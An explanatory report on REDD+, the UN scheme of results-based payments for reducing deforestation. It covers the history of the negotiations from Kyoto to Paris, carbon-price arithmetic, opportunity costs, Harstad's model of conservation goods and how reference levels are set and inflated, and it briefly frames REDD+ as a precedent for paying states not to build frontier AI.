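# Paying countries not to clear forests: REDD+ and what it shows about paying states not to build frontier AI

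## What REDD+ pays for and how countries agreed on it

REDD+ is a framework under the United Nations climate convention for rewarding developing countries that keep carbon in their forests. REDD stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, where degradation means damage that leaves some forest standing. The plus sign covers conserving forest carbon, managing forests sustainably and increasing the carbon they hold. Trees release their carbon, mostly as carbon dioxide, when they burn or rot. Climate Funds Update, a service that tracks public climate finance, attributes 12 to 20 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions to land-use change, chiefly deforestation. Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica brought the idea to the UN negotiations in 2005, and governments agreed the main rules between 2007 and 2015.

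REDD+ is also a precedent for a newer idea, paying states not to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In both cases, the buyer pays a country not to do something valuable, and has to judge whether the country would have done it without the payment.

### The transaction

In the basic REDD+ transaction, a country clears less forest in a year than an agreed amount, and a buyer pays for the difference. The agreed amount is the reference level, which negotiators usually derive from past deforestation. Because the money follows a measured result, at a rate agreed beforehand, the usual name for it is a results-based payment. The sum is:

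payment = price per tonne of CO2 × tonnes of CO2 per hectare × (reference hectares − actual hectares)

Suppose a country has a reference level of 1,000,000 hectares of clearing a year, clears only 700,000, and so avoids clearing 300,000. Suppose each hectare holds 100 tonnes of carbon. Carbon has an atomic mass of 12 and carbon dioxide a molecular mass of 44, so 100 tonnes of carbon become 100 × 44/12, or about 367 tonnes, of carbon dioxide. The avoided emissions are 300,000 × 367, or about 110 million tonnes. At $5 a tonne, the country earns about $550 million.

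A satellite can observe only the 700,000 hectares cleared. The parties negotiate the reference level, and the payment is very sensitive to it. If they had agreed on 1,100,000 hectares, the country would have earned a third more for the same year, with the same amount of clearing.

Four terms recur in arguments about such payments. Additionality means that a result would not have occurred without the payment. If ranchers clear less land because beef prices fall, the country is still paid under the formula, even though the result is not additional. Leakage is an increase in clearing outside the covered area caused by restraint inside it, as when a logging company moves across a border. A reversal is the later loss of forest carbon that a buyer has already paid for, which older UN texts discuss as non-permanence. Verification is an independent check that the reported result is real, based on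 satellite images, ground plots and the country's own calculations.

### Why the Kyoto Protocol left standing forests out

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 put binding limits on the emissions of industrialised countries. It also created the Clean Development Mechanism, under which projects in developing countries could earn credits that industrialised countries could buy and count towards their limits. Governments disagreed over whether protecting forests should earn credits, and this dispute contributed to the collapse of the UN talks at The Hague in 2000, according to Silva-Chávez and Petsonk (2006), two staff members of the American group Environmental Defense. A year later, governments agreed on a rulebook, the Marrakesh Accords, that allowed credits under the mechanism for planting trees but not for avoiding deforestation.

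Schlamadinger, Ciccarese and colleagues (2005) give four reasons for excluding avoided deforestation in *Should We Include Avoidance of Deforestation in the International Response*. Three are technical: leakage, non-permanence, and uncertainty about how much clearing a project had prevented. The fourth is scale. Tropical deforestation was so large that credits for preventing it could have met much of the industrialised countries' obligations, leaving them with less reason to cut their use of coal and oil. Brazil, which has the largest tropical forest, had opposed including avoided deforestation.

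Under the resulting rules, an industrialised country had to account for its own deforestation. A developing country could earn credits by planting trees on land that had no forest in 1990, but it earned nothing if it stopped clearing existing forest. The planting credits expired, so the buyer had to replace them later, and a buyer could cover no more than 1 per cent of its base-year emissions with them each year. The European Union excluded land-use credits from its emissions trading scheme. By July 2009, according to Brookings (2016), forestry made up 0.36 per cent of the mechanism's registered projects and 0.09 per cent of its annual emission reductions.

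### Compensated reduction and the 2005 proposal

Researchers at Brazilian and American institutes found the way around the technical objections and presented it on the margins of the 2003 UN climate conference. Santilli, Moutinho and colleagues (2005), in *Tropical Deforestation and the Kyoto Protocol*, called it "compensated reduction". It differed mainly in measuring deforestation across whole countries instead of individual projects. A country would volunteer to bring its national deforestation below a historical average over a five-year period. If satellite images showed success, it could issue carbon certificates and sell them to governments or investors. A country that took the money would agree not to let deforestation rise again. If it broke this promise, it would have to take the increase as a mandatory target in the next period.

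National accounting deals well with leakage inside a country, since clearing that moves from one province to another still counts in the national total. It does not address clearing that moves abroad, and the group conceded that only wider participation would solve that problem. The group was also willing to relax the historical rule for countries with much forest and little clearing, such as Peru and Bolivia, which might receive baselines above their recent rates to encourage them to join.

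They were bolder about additionality, arguing that nobody needed to prove that a sustained fall in clearing would not have happened anyway. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon had risen from 18,165 square kilometres in 2001 to about 23,750 in 2004, and they saw no sign of decline in any major tropical region. The argument relied on a forecast rather than evidence, and the forecast was soon in doubt. Silva-Chávez and Petsonk report that at the UN conference in Montreal in December 2005, Brazil announced that it had already achieved major reductions, although no international payment of the proposed kind yet existed. A country could evidently bring clearing below its historical average through its own policies, and under the proposal a buyer would still have paid for the reduction.

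Schlamadinger and colleagues welcomed the idea but raised two other points. First, the promised permanence depended on the host country accepting full liability for its forest carbon in all later periods, so a country could choose whether to join but would be bound once it had. Second, the climate would gain only if industrialised countries accepted stricter targets in exchange for access to forest credits. If their targets stayed the same, each forest tonne they bought would replace a tonne they would otherwise have cut at home. This substitution could be large, since Santilli's group had observed that emissions from deforestation in Brazil and Indonesia alone equalled four-fifths of the cuts the Kyoto Protocol required.

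Papua New Guinea turned the research proposal into a diplomatic one. At a UN seminar in Bonn on 17 May 2005, its ambassador, Robert G. Aisi, complained that the Kyoto rules discriminated against rainforest countries and asked for access to the world's carbon markets (*Statement by H.E. Robert G. Aisi*, 2005). He answered the old objections much as the researchers had. National baselines would address additionality and leakage. For permanence, he proposed a carbon bank that would credit early action and debit failures, with commercial insurance against fire and flood. He insisted on full tradability, since "a ton is a ton is a ton". On 28 July his government asked for a place on the agenda in Montreal, and it also made a joint submission with Costa Rica. The official record, UNFCCC's *Reducing emissions from deforestation in developing countries* (2005), lists Costa Rica and seven other countries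 as supporters of the agenda item, including Bolivia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The group hoped to receive market prices. Credits in Europe were then trading at about $25 a tonne, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rain Forest Nations Seek Incentive to Conserve*, and some economists foresaw billions of dollars for the group. (At $25, the 110 million tonnes in the worked example would earn $2.75 billion.) The newspaper also reported that Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, feared a "pay-to-pollute principle", and that environmental groups in Papua New Guinea doubted their government could stop illegal logging whatever it signed.

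Only the United States voiced reluctance in Montreal, but the conference did not commit to any payments. In the draft conclusions of 6 December, *Reducing emissions from deforestation in developing countries* (UNFCCC, 2005), governments invited written views by March 2006 and asked their scientific advisory body to report back in December 2007. That timetable led to the conference in Bali.

### The UN decisions from Bali to Paris

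Governments wrote the rules at the Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting of the climate convention's members. Each decision has a number, such as 2/CP.13 for the second decision of the thirteenth conference. UNFCCC's *Decision booklet REDD+* (2016) contains the main texts up to 2015.

At Bali in 2007, in decision 2/CP.13, governments invited one another to reduce deforestation "on a voluntary basis" and to try out demonstration activities. An annex outlined the later system. Under its guidance, countries should estimate results against historical emissions, "taking into account national circumstances". They should also treat local schemes as a step towards national ones, and check whether the local schemes have moved emissions elsewhere.

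At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a new climate treaty but did adopt technical guidance on forests, in decision 4/CP.15. They asked developing countries to build monitoring systems that combine remote sensing with measurements on the ground. They also strengthened the Bali compromise on reference levels, saying that countries should start from historical data and "adjust for national circumstances". That phrase let a country argue for a level above its past average.

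Most of the structure dates from Cancún in 2010. In decision 1/CP.16 governments named the five activities that REDD+ covers:

- cutting the emissions that come from clearing forest
- cutting the emissions that come from damage to forest left standing
- protecting the carbon that forests already hold
- managing forests so that they last
- adding to the carbon in forests, for example by letting them regrow

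A country that wanted to take part was to develop a national strategy, a reference level, a forest monitoring system and a system for reporting on safeguards. The safeguards include respect for the knowledge and rights of indigenous peoples and local communities, their full participation, transparent forest governance, and a bar on using the scheme to convert natural forest. The last two safeguards in the appendix that lists them are actions against reversals and actions to reduce displacement of emissions. At Cancún governments agreed only that these actions should be "promoted and supported", whereas Santilli's group had wanted a binding penalty for a country whose deforestation rebounded.

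They also divided the work into three phases. In the first, usually called readiness, a country draws up its strategy and trains the people who will run it. In the second, it carries out its policies and may test results-based payments on a small scale. In the third, it acts for results that it must fully measure, report and verify. Each country chooses where to start, according to its capacities and the support it receives. They phased the work because few forest countries could have measured their emissions well enough to sell a reduction. *REDD+ as Result-based Aid* (Angelsen, 2017) reports that some campaigners doubted the third phase was desirable, while other observers feared that countries would remain stuck in the first two.

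At Durban in 2011, governments defined reference levels as benchmarks expressed in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per year, and allowed countries to begin with part of their territory and imperfect data (decision 12/CP.17). They also agreed that funding could come from public or private sources and that market-based approaches "could be developed" (decision 2/CP.17).

Governments agreed on the remaining rules at Warsaw in 2013, in seven decisions known as the Warsaw Framework for REDD+. Under decision 9/CP.19, a country can obtain results-based finance only if it has all four Cancún elements in place, has had its results measured and verified, and has supplied its latest summary on safeguards. Expert teams assess the country's proposed reference level. The UNFCCC secretariat then publishes the results, and any payments for them, on a website called the information hub. Governments added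 that an entry on the hub "does not create any rights or obligations" for anyone, so a country can meet every requirement, have millions of tonnes verified, and still have no right to payment from any buyer.

The 2015 Paris Agreement included the scheme in a treaty. Article 5 encourages countries to carry out and support the framework they had already agreed, including through results-based payments. It sets no price or budget and does not oblige any country to pay.

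### From carbon markets to aid budgets

In 2007 and 2008, most governments that submitted views expected public money to fund the preparatory years and carbon markets to pay for results after that. The market stage needed buyers, and companies and states buy forest credits in quantity when they face a binding cap on their emissions and credits cost less than cutting those emissions. Angelsen explains that the plan assumed a global agreement with binding national caps. The Copenhagen summit did not produce one, and under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own contribution.

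Concerns about scale from the Kyoto years also persisted. NewClimate Institute (2018), a German research organisation, still listed a possible oversupply of credits among the risks of bringing REDD+ into carbon markets. It added that volatile prices are poorly suited to long-term forest protection, and that no crediting mechanism with international oversight covered avoided deforestation.

Aid ministries supplied the missing money. They already had staff and channels for sending money to forest countries, they could relabel existing forestry projects, and REDD+ spending counted towards their international aid targets. Norway was the first large donor. By 2014 about 90 per cent of international REDD+ funding came from public sources, mainly aid budgets.

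The change of payer altered the incentives. A company buying credits to meet a cap has reason to refuse any that its regulator will not accept. An aid agency is under pressure to spend its yearly budget, because leaving money unspent risks a smaller budget the next year. Angelsen quotes a development official who complained in 2011 about how hard it was "to spend money on REDD+". He also cites an analysis of earlier World Bank lending, which found that a borrower's compliance with the agreed conditions had no effect on whether the Bank paid out the money. Those loans were tied to economic reforms, whose results are harder to observe than changes in forests, but the finding is still relevant to whether a donor will withhold payment when deforestation rises.

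No single figure captures the scheme's finances. In its March 2026 count, Climate Funds Update found $6.3 billion in pledges to multilateral REDD+ funds since 2008 and $5.1 billion in approvals, about $626 million of it in 2025. A large share went on readiness. Payments to countries for verified results are much smaller:

| Source | Results-based finance | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Green Climate Fund, pilot programme | $497 million | eight projects |
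| Green Climate Fund, 2025 approvals | $156 million | Laos, Papua New Guinea, Uganda |
| World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility | $235 million | ten countries |

These come to $888 million. Adding the $1.5 billion that donors have deposited in Brazil's Amazon Fund, which raises money based on the country's reduced emissions but spends it on projects, would bring the total to about $2.4 billion. Neither sum includes direct payments between governments outside these funds, or purchases by companies. The $550 million in the worked example, one year's result for one large country at a low price, is more than the Green Climate Fund paid in its entire pilot.

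Papua New Guinea, which had asked for market access in 2005, launched its own results-based programme on 29 May 2026. The Green Climate Fund is providing $63.4 million for 17 million tonnes of reductions, according to PNG REDD+'s *Papua New Guinea secures USD 63.4 million to protect forests* (2026). The fund is paying about $3.70 a tonne for results the country achieved between 2014 and 2016.

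## What a payment must cover, and why buyers delay

Papua New Guinea is receiving $3.70 a tonne, and whether that could protect a forest depends on what people could earn by clearing it. An owner who keeps the forest gives up that income, which economists call the opportunity cost. A buyer who offers less must rely on the owner's goodwill or on the police.

### Turning land values into a carbon price

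The price of cleared land is a convenient measure of opportunity cost, because it reflects the income people expect from the land over many years. Dividing it by the carbon dioxide in the forest gives a break-even price:

break-even price per tonne = value of cleared land per hectare ÷ tonnes of CO2 per hectare

If a hectare of forest holds 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as in the earlier worked example, a payment must be about $5.45 a tonne to match land worth $2,000 a hectare, and about $27 a tonne to match land worth $10,000. Forest that holds more carbon per hectare is cheaper to protect per tonne. From 2011 Brazil's Amazon Fund assumed 132.3 tonnes of carbon a hectare instead of 100, which lowers the two prices to about $4.10 and $20.60. An owner who can sell the timber will want more, and one who has to pay for the clearing will accept less.

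The formula also assumes that one payment buys permanent protection. If the owner may clear the land a year later, the buyer has bought only a year's delay. For land worth $2,000 that earns 10 per cent a year, the delay costs the owner about $200, or 55 cents a tonne.

### The customary $5

The price of $5 a tonne goes back at least to the Amazon Fund, which Brazil set up in 2008. Angelsen calculates that, at the fund's original carbon density, this comes to $1,833 a hectare, slightly less than the cheaper land in the example is worth. Other buyers later used the same price. Donors to a World Bank fund offered at most $5, according to a statement quoted in the blog REDD-Monitor's *Carbon Fund Participants note their current willingness to pay up to US$5/t*. When the Green Climate Fund opened its pilot programme in 2017, it fixed the price at $5 in advance to match existing agreements, according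 to the forestry research organisation CIFOR-ICRAF. Norway doubled its guaranteed minimum to $10 in 2020, on condition that countries improved their monitoring. Doyle (2020), reporting for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, called $5 the international standard until then. The LEAF Coalition, a group of governments and companies that buys forest credits, also pays more than $5.

The $5 price seems to have spread because later deals copied earlier ones, and donors had a budgetary reason to keep it low. Angelsen estimates that halving tropical deforestation at $5 a tonne, with reference levels based only on past clearing, would cost $9–10 billion a year. Donors had by then pledged about $10 billion in total.

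### Cattle land and oil palm

Most cleared land in the Brazilian Amazon is cattle pasture, much of it poor. In *Carbon prices, forest conservation and reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Assunção, Hansen and colleagues (2026) divided the region into 1,043 sites and estimated the cattle income and potential forest carbon of each. They imagined a single planner choosing between pasture and forest across all the sites. Brazil's actual clearing between 1995 and 2008 was about what this planner would have chosen if it valued a tonne of carbon dioxide at $6.80. The estimate falls to between $2.80 and $5.60 if the planner is wary of errors in the data.

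In addition to this, a foreign buyer in the model pays for each net tonne the region absorbs, so the region earns money when forest regrows and loses it when forest is cleared. With no payment, farmland expands from 15 to about 20 per cent of the region in 30 years. At $10 a tonne, it shrinks well below its 2017 area, and at $25 the forest returns on a large scale. The next table shows the changes from each payment, in billions of dollars of present value (future sums discounted to today).

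| Payment per tonne | Farm output lost | Payments received | Gain in forest services |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 288 | 128 | 195 |
| $15 | 328 | 228 | 211 |
| $20 | 350 | 325 | 218 |
| $25 | 360 | 417 | 221 |

Assunção and colleagues conclude that even $10 compensates Brazil for its lost farm output, but only if Brazil counts the forest services, which they value at Brazil's own $6.80 a tonne. A finance minister who counted only money would need between $20 and $25. But the study measures farm output by sales, without subtracting the cost of labour and other inputs, so the real loss is smaller than the table shows. It did not test a payment of $5.

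Oil palm is harder for forest credits to compete with. REDD-Monitor, which is critical of the whole scheme, judged that credits at $5 a tonne would offer plantations little competition. It gave no estimate of plantation income, but by the break-even formula, at 367 tonnes a hectare, $5 a tonne is enough only where a plantation is worth less than $1,833 a hectare. A plantation that made a profit of $500 a hectare each year would be worth $5,000 a hectare at a 10 per cent discount rate, and credits would have to sell for almost $14 a tonne to match that.

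Estimates for REDD+ as a whole are also mostly above the customary price. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, puts the cost at $6 to $62 per tonne of emissions avoided, with 80 per cent confidence. Climate Policy Initiative calculated the income from restoring the tropical land deforested between 2001 and 2023. At $25 a tonne, about 120 million hectares would each earn more than $5,000 in present value, enough to compete with farming where land is cheap.

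### Average and marginal cost

The cost of protecting forest varies so much from place to place that a country's average cost is a poor guide to the price a buyer must offer. Suppose the country in the earlier example can avoid clearing 300,000 hectares, in three equal blocks that cost $1, $4 and $10 a tonne to protect, or $5 on average. At a price of $5, the country will protect only the two cheaper blocks, because it would lose $5 on every tonne in the third. It receives about $367 million for costs of $183 million and keeps the difference. To save the third block, the buyer must offer $10 a tonne, the marginal cost. If that price applies to every tonne, the buyer pays $1.1 billion for protection that costs the country $550 million.

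A buyer can reduce this surplus by not paying for the cheapest tonnes. In the Amazon model, the buyer does this in effect by paying only for net absorption. At $10 a tonne, the region absorbs 13.7 billion tonnes over 30 years instead of emitting 14.7 billion. The buyer pays $137 billion for a total change of 28.4 billion tonnes, or $4.80 a tonne. A programme can therefore cost about $5 a tonne on average while offering $10 a tonne for the next hectare.

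The price for the next hectare matters only if the buyer will pay it. Angelsen points out that when a country expects to deliver more results than the available money can pay for, the payment becomes a lump sum, and protecting one more hectare earns nothing. UNFCCC (2018) lists the tonnes for which Norway paid Brazil. For 2012, the Amazon Fund's technical committee attested 580 million tonnes of emission reductions, and Norway paid for 33 million. Over 2006 to 2015, Norway paid for about 5 per cent of the attested total, so the price of $5 a tonne averaged about 26 cents across all attested tonnes.

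### The landholder's loss and the state's costs

REDD+ pays governments, whose costs differ from a rancher's. The rancher loses the income from the land, while the government loses the taxes on that income and has to pay for enforcement. Enforcement can be cheap. Climate Policy Initiative cites an estimate that Brazil's satellite alert system, DETER, avoided more than 10 billion tonnes of emissions at less than $1 a tonne by directing inspectors to new clearings.

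If enforcement costs $1 a tonne and the state would have collected 15 per cent of the land's value in tax, protecting the hectare worth $10,000 costs the state $367 in enforcement and $1,500 in lost tax. The total is slightly more than the $1,833 it receives at $5 a tonne. For the hectare worth $2,000, the state's cost is only $667. A government can therefore come out ahead at a price too low to compensate the landholder, provided it can enforce the law and withstand landholders' anger. Much clearing in the Amazon is illegal, and a state may reasonably refuse to compensate people for obeying the law, but those people still lose income and can vote against the government.

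The loss to the national economy may also be smaller than the sum of private losses, because labour and capital can move to other uses. Assunção, Arbache and colleagues (2025), in *The Forest-Climate Nexus*, found no direct relationship between deforestation and income per head across 91 tropical countries, and inferred that protecting forests does not hold back development. Rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides their forests, so the comparison is too coarse to support that inference for any one country.

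### Harstad's conservation good

Even a price above the opportunity cost may not produce a sale. The economist Bård Harstad explains why with a model of what he calls a conservation good, something a buyer wants left unused and would pay for only to stop its owner from using it. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, uses five quantities:

- C is the owner's gain from cutting the forest, including the later income from farming.
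- E is the buyer's loss if the owner cuts it.
- D is the buyer's direct gain from owning it, which is negative if guarding the forest is expensive.
- P is the price.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of one dollar received next period.

In each period, the buyer first decides whether to buy the forest. If he does not, the owner decides whether to cut it. A sale or a cut ends the game. Otherwise, both sides face the same choices in the next period. The forest is a conservation good if D < C < D + E. This means that owning the forest (D) is worth less to the buyer than cutting it is to the owner (C), but owning it and avoiding the loss from cutting (D + E) are together worth more, so some price would suit both.

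Suppose the buyer always buys. The owner, expecting a sale next period, will then leave the forest standing even if the buyer skips a turn, so he can keep his money for now. If instead he never buys, the owner will cut at once. But a buyer facing a certain cut would rather pay. Neither plan is stable, and what remains is an equilibrium in which both sides act with some probability. When P lies between C/δ and D + E, the chances in each period are:

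chance of buying = C/(P − C) × (1 − δ)/δ

chance of cutting, if the buyer has not bought = (1 − δ)(P − D) / (E − δ(P − D))

The first formula gives the chance of buying that makes the owner indifferent between cutting now and waiting for a sale. The second gives the chance of cutting that makes the buyer indifferent between paying now and taking the risk. If C = 1, D = 0, E = 4, P = 2 and δ = 0.9, the chance of buying is 1/1 × 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent, and the chance of cutting is 0.2/2.2, or 9 per cent. In any period the forest is sold with probability 0.111 and cut with probability 0.889 × 0.091 = 0.081, so the buyer eventually gets it with probability 0.111/(0.111 + 0.081), or 58 per cent. In the other 42 per cent of cases, the owner gains 1 by cutting a forest worth 4 to the buyer.

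Harstad shows that the same formulas apply without chance if the forest can be divided. They then give the fractions of it that the parties buy and cut in each period, and the forest shrinks gradually.

### What the owner gains by changing the terms

The formulas give some odd results when the numbers change:

| Case | Chance of buying | Chance of cutting | Eventually bought | Owner's expected gain |
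|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 11% | 9% | 58% | 1.11 |
| Price rises to 3 | 6% | 23% | 20% | 1.11 |
| Gain from cutting rises to 1.5 | 33% | 9% | 85% | 1.67 |
| Buyer's loss rises to 6, same price | 11% | 5% | 72% | 1.11 |
| Buyer's loss rises to 6, price rises to 2.67 | 7% | 7% | 49% | 1.11 |

A higher price makes the forest less safe, because the buyer hesitates more and the owner has to threaten more to get paid. In the last row, the forest is worth more to the buyer, and the price rises as it would if the two sides bargained and the owner kept the same share of the gains from trade. The forest is then less likely to survive.

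The last column shows the incentive that worries Harstad. The owner's expected gain is C/δ, regardless of the buyer's loss. She gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to conserve, for example by protecting rare species, because the buyer responds to a higher price by buying less often. But raising C by 0.5 earns her 0.56. She can do this by building roads, adding logging capacity or negotiating access to timber markets, all of which make the threat to cut more credible and the buyer quicker to pay. By the same logic, a timber boycott that lowers C reduces the pressure on the buyer to pay, and may do little for the forest.

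*Paying the Piper* (Daley and Llavero Pasquina, 2025) raises the same concern about paying countries to leave oil in the ground. It argues that payments for proven reserves would reward exploration, and that owners could threaten to drill unless they were paid. It also describes Ecuador's 2007 offer to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní national park untouched if other countries paid half the expected revenue. Ecuador had raised only a fraction of the money when the plan collapsed in 2013. This fits the model, though buyers could also have held back because they doubted that later Ecuadorian governments would keep the promise.

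Additional buyers make matters worse because each hopes that another will pay. The chance that somebody buys stays the same, but the owner must cut faster to make any of them act. Harstad adds that this arrangement is unstable. If one buyer becomes slightly more willing to pay, the others stop, and only one active buyer remains. REDD+ looks somewhat like this single-buyer case, since Norway alone supplied more than 40 per cent of international funding by Angelsen's account.

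### Leasing and purchase

Harstad regards REDD+ agreements as leases. The buyer pays for a period of restraint, the owner keeps and guards the forest, and both face the same choice again when the period ends. The risk of cutting therefore never ends. Suppose the rent in the example is 0.2 a period, which, if paid forever, has the same present value as the price of 2. The buyer rents in 56 per cent of periods, and in each of the others the owner cuts with probability 9 per cent. The forest has a 66 per cent chance of standing after ten periods, slightly better than the 63 per cent under a sales market. After fifty periods the chance is 13 per cent, while under a sales market it never falls below 58 per cent.

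Leasing has the advantage when the owner can guard the forest much more cheaply than the buyer. A foreign government would struggle to police land in the Amazon, and might fear that Brazil would take it back. Harstad represents both problems by a negative D. In the version of the model with continuous time, where r is the yearly discount rate and T the length of the lease in years, the two sides prefer a lease if:

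−D > (P − C)/(e^(rT) − 1)

With P − C = 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, a five-year lease is better than a purchase if guarding costs the buyer at least 1.54 more than it costs the owner. For a twenty-year lease, a difference of 0.16 is enough. Harstad concludes that countries will buy conservation at home and lease it abroad, citing national parks and REDD+ as examples. Few states would sell territory to a foreign government at any price, so this pattern would probably exist even without his mechanism.

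Buyers can also make a lease more durable by holding back some of the money. In the Amazon cattle model, Assunção and colleagues put 15 per cent of a $25 payment into a fund that Brazil would lose if it abandoned the plan. If the fund started paying out interest after 21 years, Brazil would never gain by returning to clearing. Climate Policy Initiative describes a later proposal by Harstad with a similar purpose, in which the payments are loans that a country must repay only if it clears the forest.

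### How far the model depends on its assumptions

Harstad acknowledges that his results depend on the buyer being able to avoid negotiating. If the owner could force the buyer to negotiate, they would agree at once. The assumption is realistic for REDD+, because the UN rules oblige no one to pay, even for verified results. It fits less well after a donor has signed an agreement with a fixed price and formula, since withholding the money would then harm its diplomatic relations. The model is better at explaining why so few such agreements exist than how donors behave after signing one.

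Delay also requires a price high enough that the owner would rather wait to sell than cut now. If the price is between C and C/δ (1 and 1.11 in the example), she would rather cut now than sell next period, so the buyer buys immediately. Whether bargaining leads to such a price depends on what happens when talks fail. The 2013 version assumes that the owner then cuts. An earlier version (Harstad 2011) assumed that failed talks left the risk of cutting unchanged and that the owner named the price. If she can commit to a price in advance, she chooses the highest, and with patient players the forest is certain to disappear. If the buyer has any bargaining power under those rules, the price falls to C and he buys immediately. Real governments rarely clear a forest because a negotiation has failed, so the 2013 assumption may overstate the threat.

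A uniform price per tonne causes both problems. On good oil palm land, $5 is probably below C, so no trade takes place. On poor pasture, it may be well above C, which gives the buyer a reason to wait. A buyer who could offer each owner slightly more than the land is worth would avoid both problems, but would need to know how much every hectare could earn.

Finally, Harstad assumes that strategies are stationary, meaning that neither side acts differently because of the date. Without this restriction, a deadline can save the forest. In the example, suppose both sides expect a sale in period 1 or, failing that, in period 8, 15 and so on. An owner who misses the first sale would have to wait seven periods for a payment of 2, worth 0.96 today, so she would cut and take 1. The buyer knows this and pays in period 1. Harstad rejects this equilibrium because, once the date had passed, both sides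 would do better to renegotiate and agree on a new one. His objection is convincing for two parties who can talk freely, but weaker where someone else sets the date, as when a logging ban expires and only a divided parliament could extend it.

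## How reference levels are set and inflated

A buyer and a country that have settled on a price still have to agree on how many tonnes the country has saved. Suppose a country's forests emit 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year. At $5 a tonne, the payment depends on the reference level:

| Reference level (million tonnes) | Credited reduction (million tonnes) | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | $75 million |
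| 100 | 40 | $200 million |
| 120 | 60 | $300 million |

Nobody can determine by measurement which row is right, because the right level is what the country would have emitted if nobody had offered to pay. Once somebody has offered, analysts can only estimate that level from the country's own past or from places where no one paid.

### Business as usual and the crediting baseline

Angelsen points out that negotiators use "reference level" to mean two things. A business-as-usual baseline is a forecast of emissions without the payment. A crediting baseline, which works more like a quota, is the emissions level below which the country starts to earn money. The two sides can agree on the forecast and still bargain over the crediting baseline.

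Setting them equal is simple, but the buyer can overpay. In the earlier example of three blocks of forest, with a baseline of 1,000,000 hectares and a price of $5 a tonne, the country received $367 million for protection that cost it $183 million. If the buyer lowers the crediting baseline to 900,000 hectares, the country can still protect the two cheaper blocks and clear 800,000 hectares. It then receives $183 million, which just covers its costs. With any lower baseline, it would do better to stay out. Angelsen adds that a surplus for a poor country is not necessarily wasted, because the money comes mostly from aid budgets, whose main purpose is to reduce poverty.

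### Historical and rolling averages

Most reference levels start from an average of past years. The Amazon Fund uses the average of ten years' clearing and updates it every five years. Angelsen calculated that, at $5 a tonne, Brazil would have earned $10.4 billion between 2009 and 2013 under this rule, but $4.6 billion under a rolling five-year average updated every year. For 2013 alone, the figures are $1.92 billion and $301 million.

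The drawback of a rolling average is that a country's success lowers its future reference levels. Suppose a country that has always emitted 100 million tonnes a year cuts its emissions to 60 million and keeps them there. Under a five-year rolling average, its reference level falls from 100 million tonnes to 92, 84, 76, 68 and then 60 million. At $5 a tonne, the country earns $600 million over five years and nothing after that, although it still gives up the income from the land every year. Under a fixed level of 100 million, it would keep earning $200 million a year, long after anyone could say what it would otherwise have done.

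Whether a historical average is too high or too low depends partly on a country's stage of development. In forest transition theory, which Angelsen takes from a 1992 paper by Alexander Mather, a country typically begins with much forest and little clearing. Clearing then accelerates and later slows, and eventually the forest area stabilises and begins to recover. The average is too low for a country about to enter the fast phase, which would earn nothing for holding its clearing steady. It is too high for a country where clearing is already slowing, and a buyer would pay for a decline that was coming anyway. The theory does not give the size of these errors. It also does not predict when each phase will begin, so a government with plenty of forest can always argue that its fast phase is about to start.

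### Projections and national circumstances

In 2017, Papua New Guinea argued that its forest emissions would keep rising. They had grown from 35 million tonnes in 2009 to more than 42 million in 2013, and the government extended that trend in a straight line. This gave a reference level of 43.4 million tonnes for 2014, rising to 50.1 million for 2018. The first three of those five years had passed when the government submitted the projection.

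The projection passed the UN's technical assessment but broke the rules of the Green Climate Fund, the UN fund now paying the country. According to the fund's *FP273* (2025), it did not accept levels above the historical average, so Papua New Guinea recalculated using the mean of 2009 to 2013. The country then used an exception for countries with much forest and little clearing, which let it add 0.1 per cent of its forest carbon stock, spread over five years. This raised the level by 2.95 million tonnes a year, to 42.2 million.

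Papua New Guinea had reported reductions of 22.8 million tonnes for 2014 to 2016 using the straight-line projection. It claimed 17.1 million using the recalculated level, and about 8.9 million of that came from the upward adjustment. Roughly half of the claimed reduction therefore depends on the assumption that clearing would have risen.

The evidence for that view is ambiguous. The application cites fast growth in population and income, and attributes the fall in deforestation after about 2012 to government action (its own annual figures put the peak in 2013). But the fall could also mean that the pressure on the forest was weaker than the government had supposed.

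### Ways to raise the level

A government that wants a higher reference level seldom has to falsify anything, because it can choose among several defensible methods. The most obvious choice is which years to average. Brazil's level for 2011 to 2015 is the average for 1996 to 2010, which includes the worst years of clearing in the early 2000s. That level is 908 million tonnes a year, according to *REDD+ results-based payments for results achieved by Brazil in the Amazon biome* (2018), the funding application that the UN Development Programme prepared with Brazil.

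The amount of carbon dioxide counted for each hectare saved depends on the forest's assumed carbon density. The Amazon Fund first assumed 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, but the average in Brazil's UN reference level is 151.6. This raises the carbon dioxide counted per hectare from 367 tonnes to 556. The higher figure may well be closer to the truth, since it draws on 2,292 sample plots. But converting tree measurements to carbon involves choices that can affect the result. UNDP cites a test in which three equations developed for the central Amazon overstated biomass per hectare in the southern Amazon by 6 to 19 per cent.

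A definition of forest inflates the result if it covers past clearing but misses present clearing. Brazil's satellite programme maps clearings larger than 6.25 hectares. If farmers used to clear large blocks and now clear small ones, the old clearings raise the reference level while some of the new ones go unrecorded. The UN assessors encouraged Brazil to keep monitoring small clearings to show that it was not leaving out a significant amount of deforestation.

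The choice of activities has a similar effect. Brazil's level covers deforestation but not degradation. The assessors considered this cautious, because it leaves some past emissions out of the level. It also means Brazil loses no credits if logging and fires later do more damage without clearing the forest completely.

Finally, a country whose clearing has fallen gains by updating its reference level late, because the old average still includes the years of heavier clearing. Brazil measured its results for 2014 and 2015 against an average that ended in 2010.

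### What the UN assessors can refuse

Under decision 13/CP.19, part of the Warsaw Framework, experts in land-use accounting examine each proposed reference level. They check whether the country has followed the guidelines and whether an outsider could reconstruct its figures. They can ask for data, suggest changes that the country may make in a revised submission, and publish a list of weaknesses. They cannot reject the level or substitute a lower one, and they must not judge the domestic policies that the country took into account in setting it.

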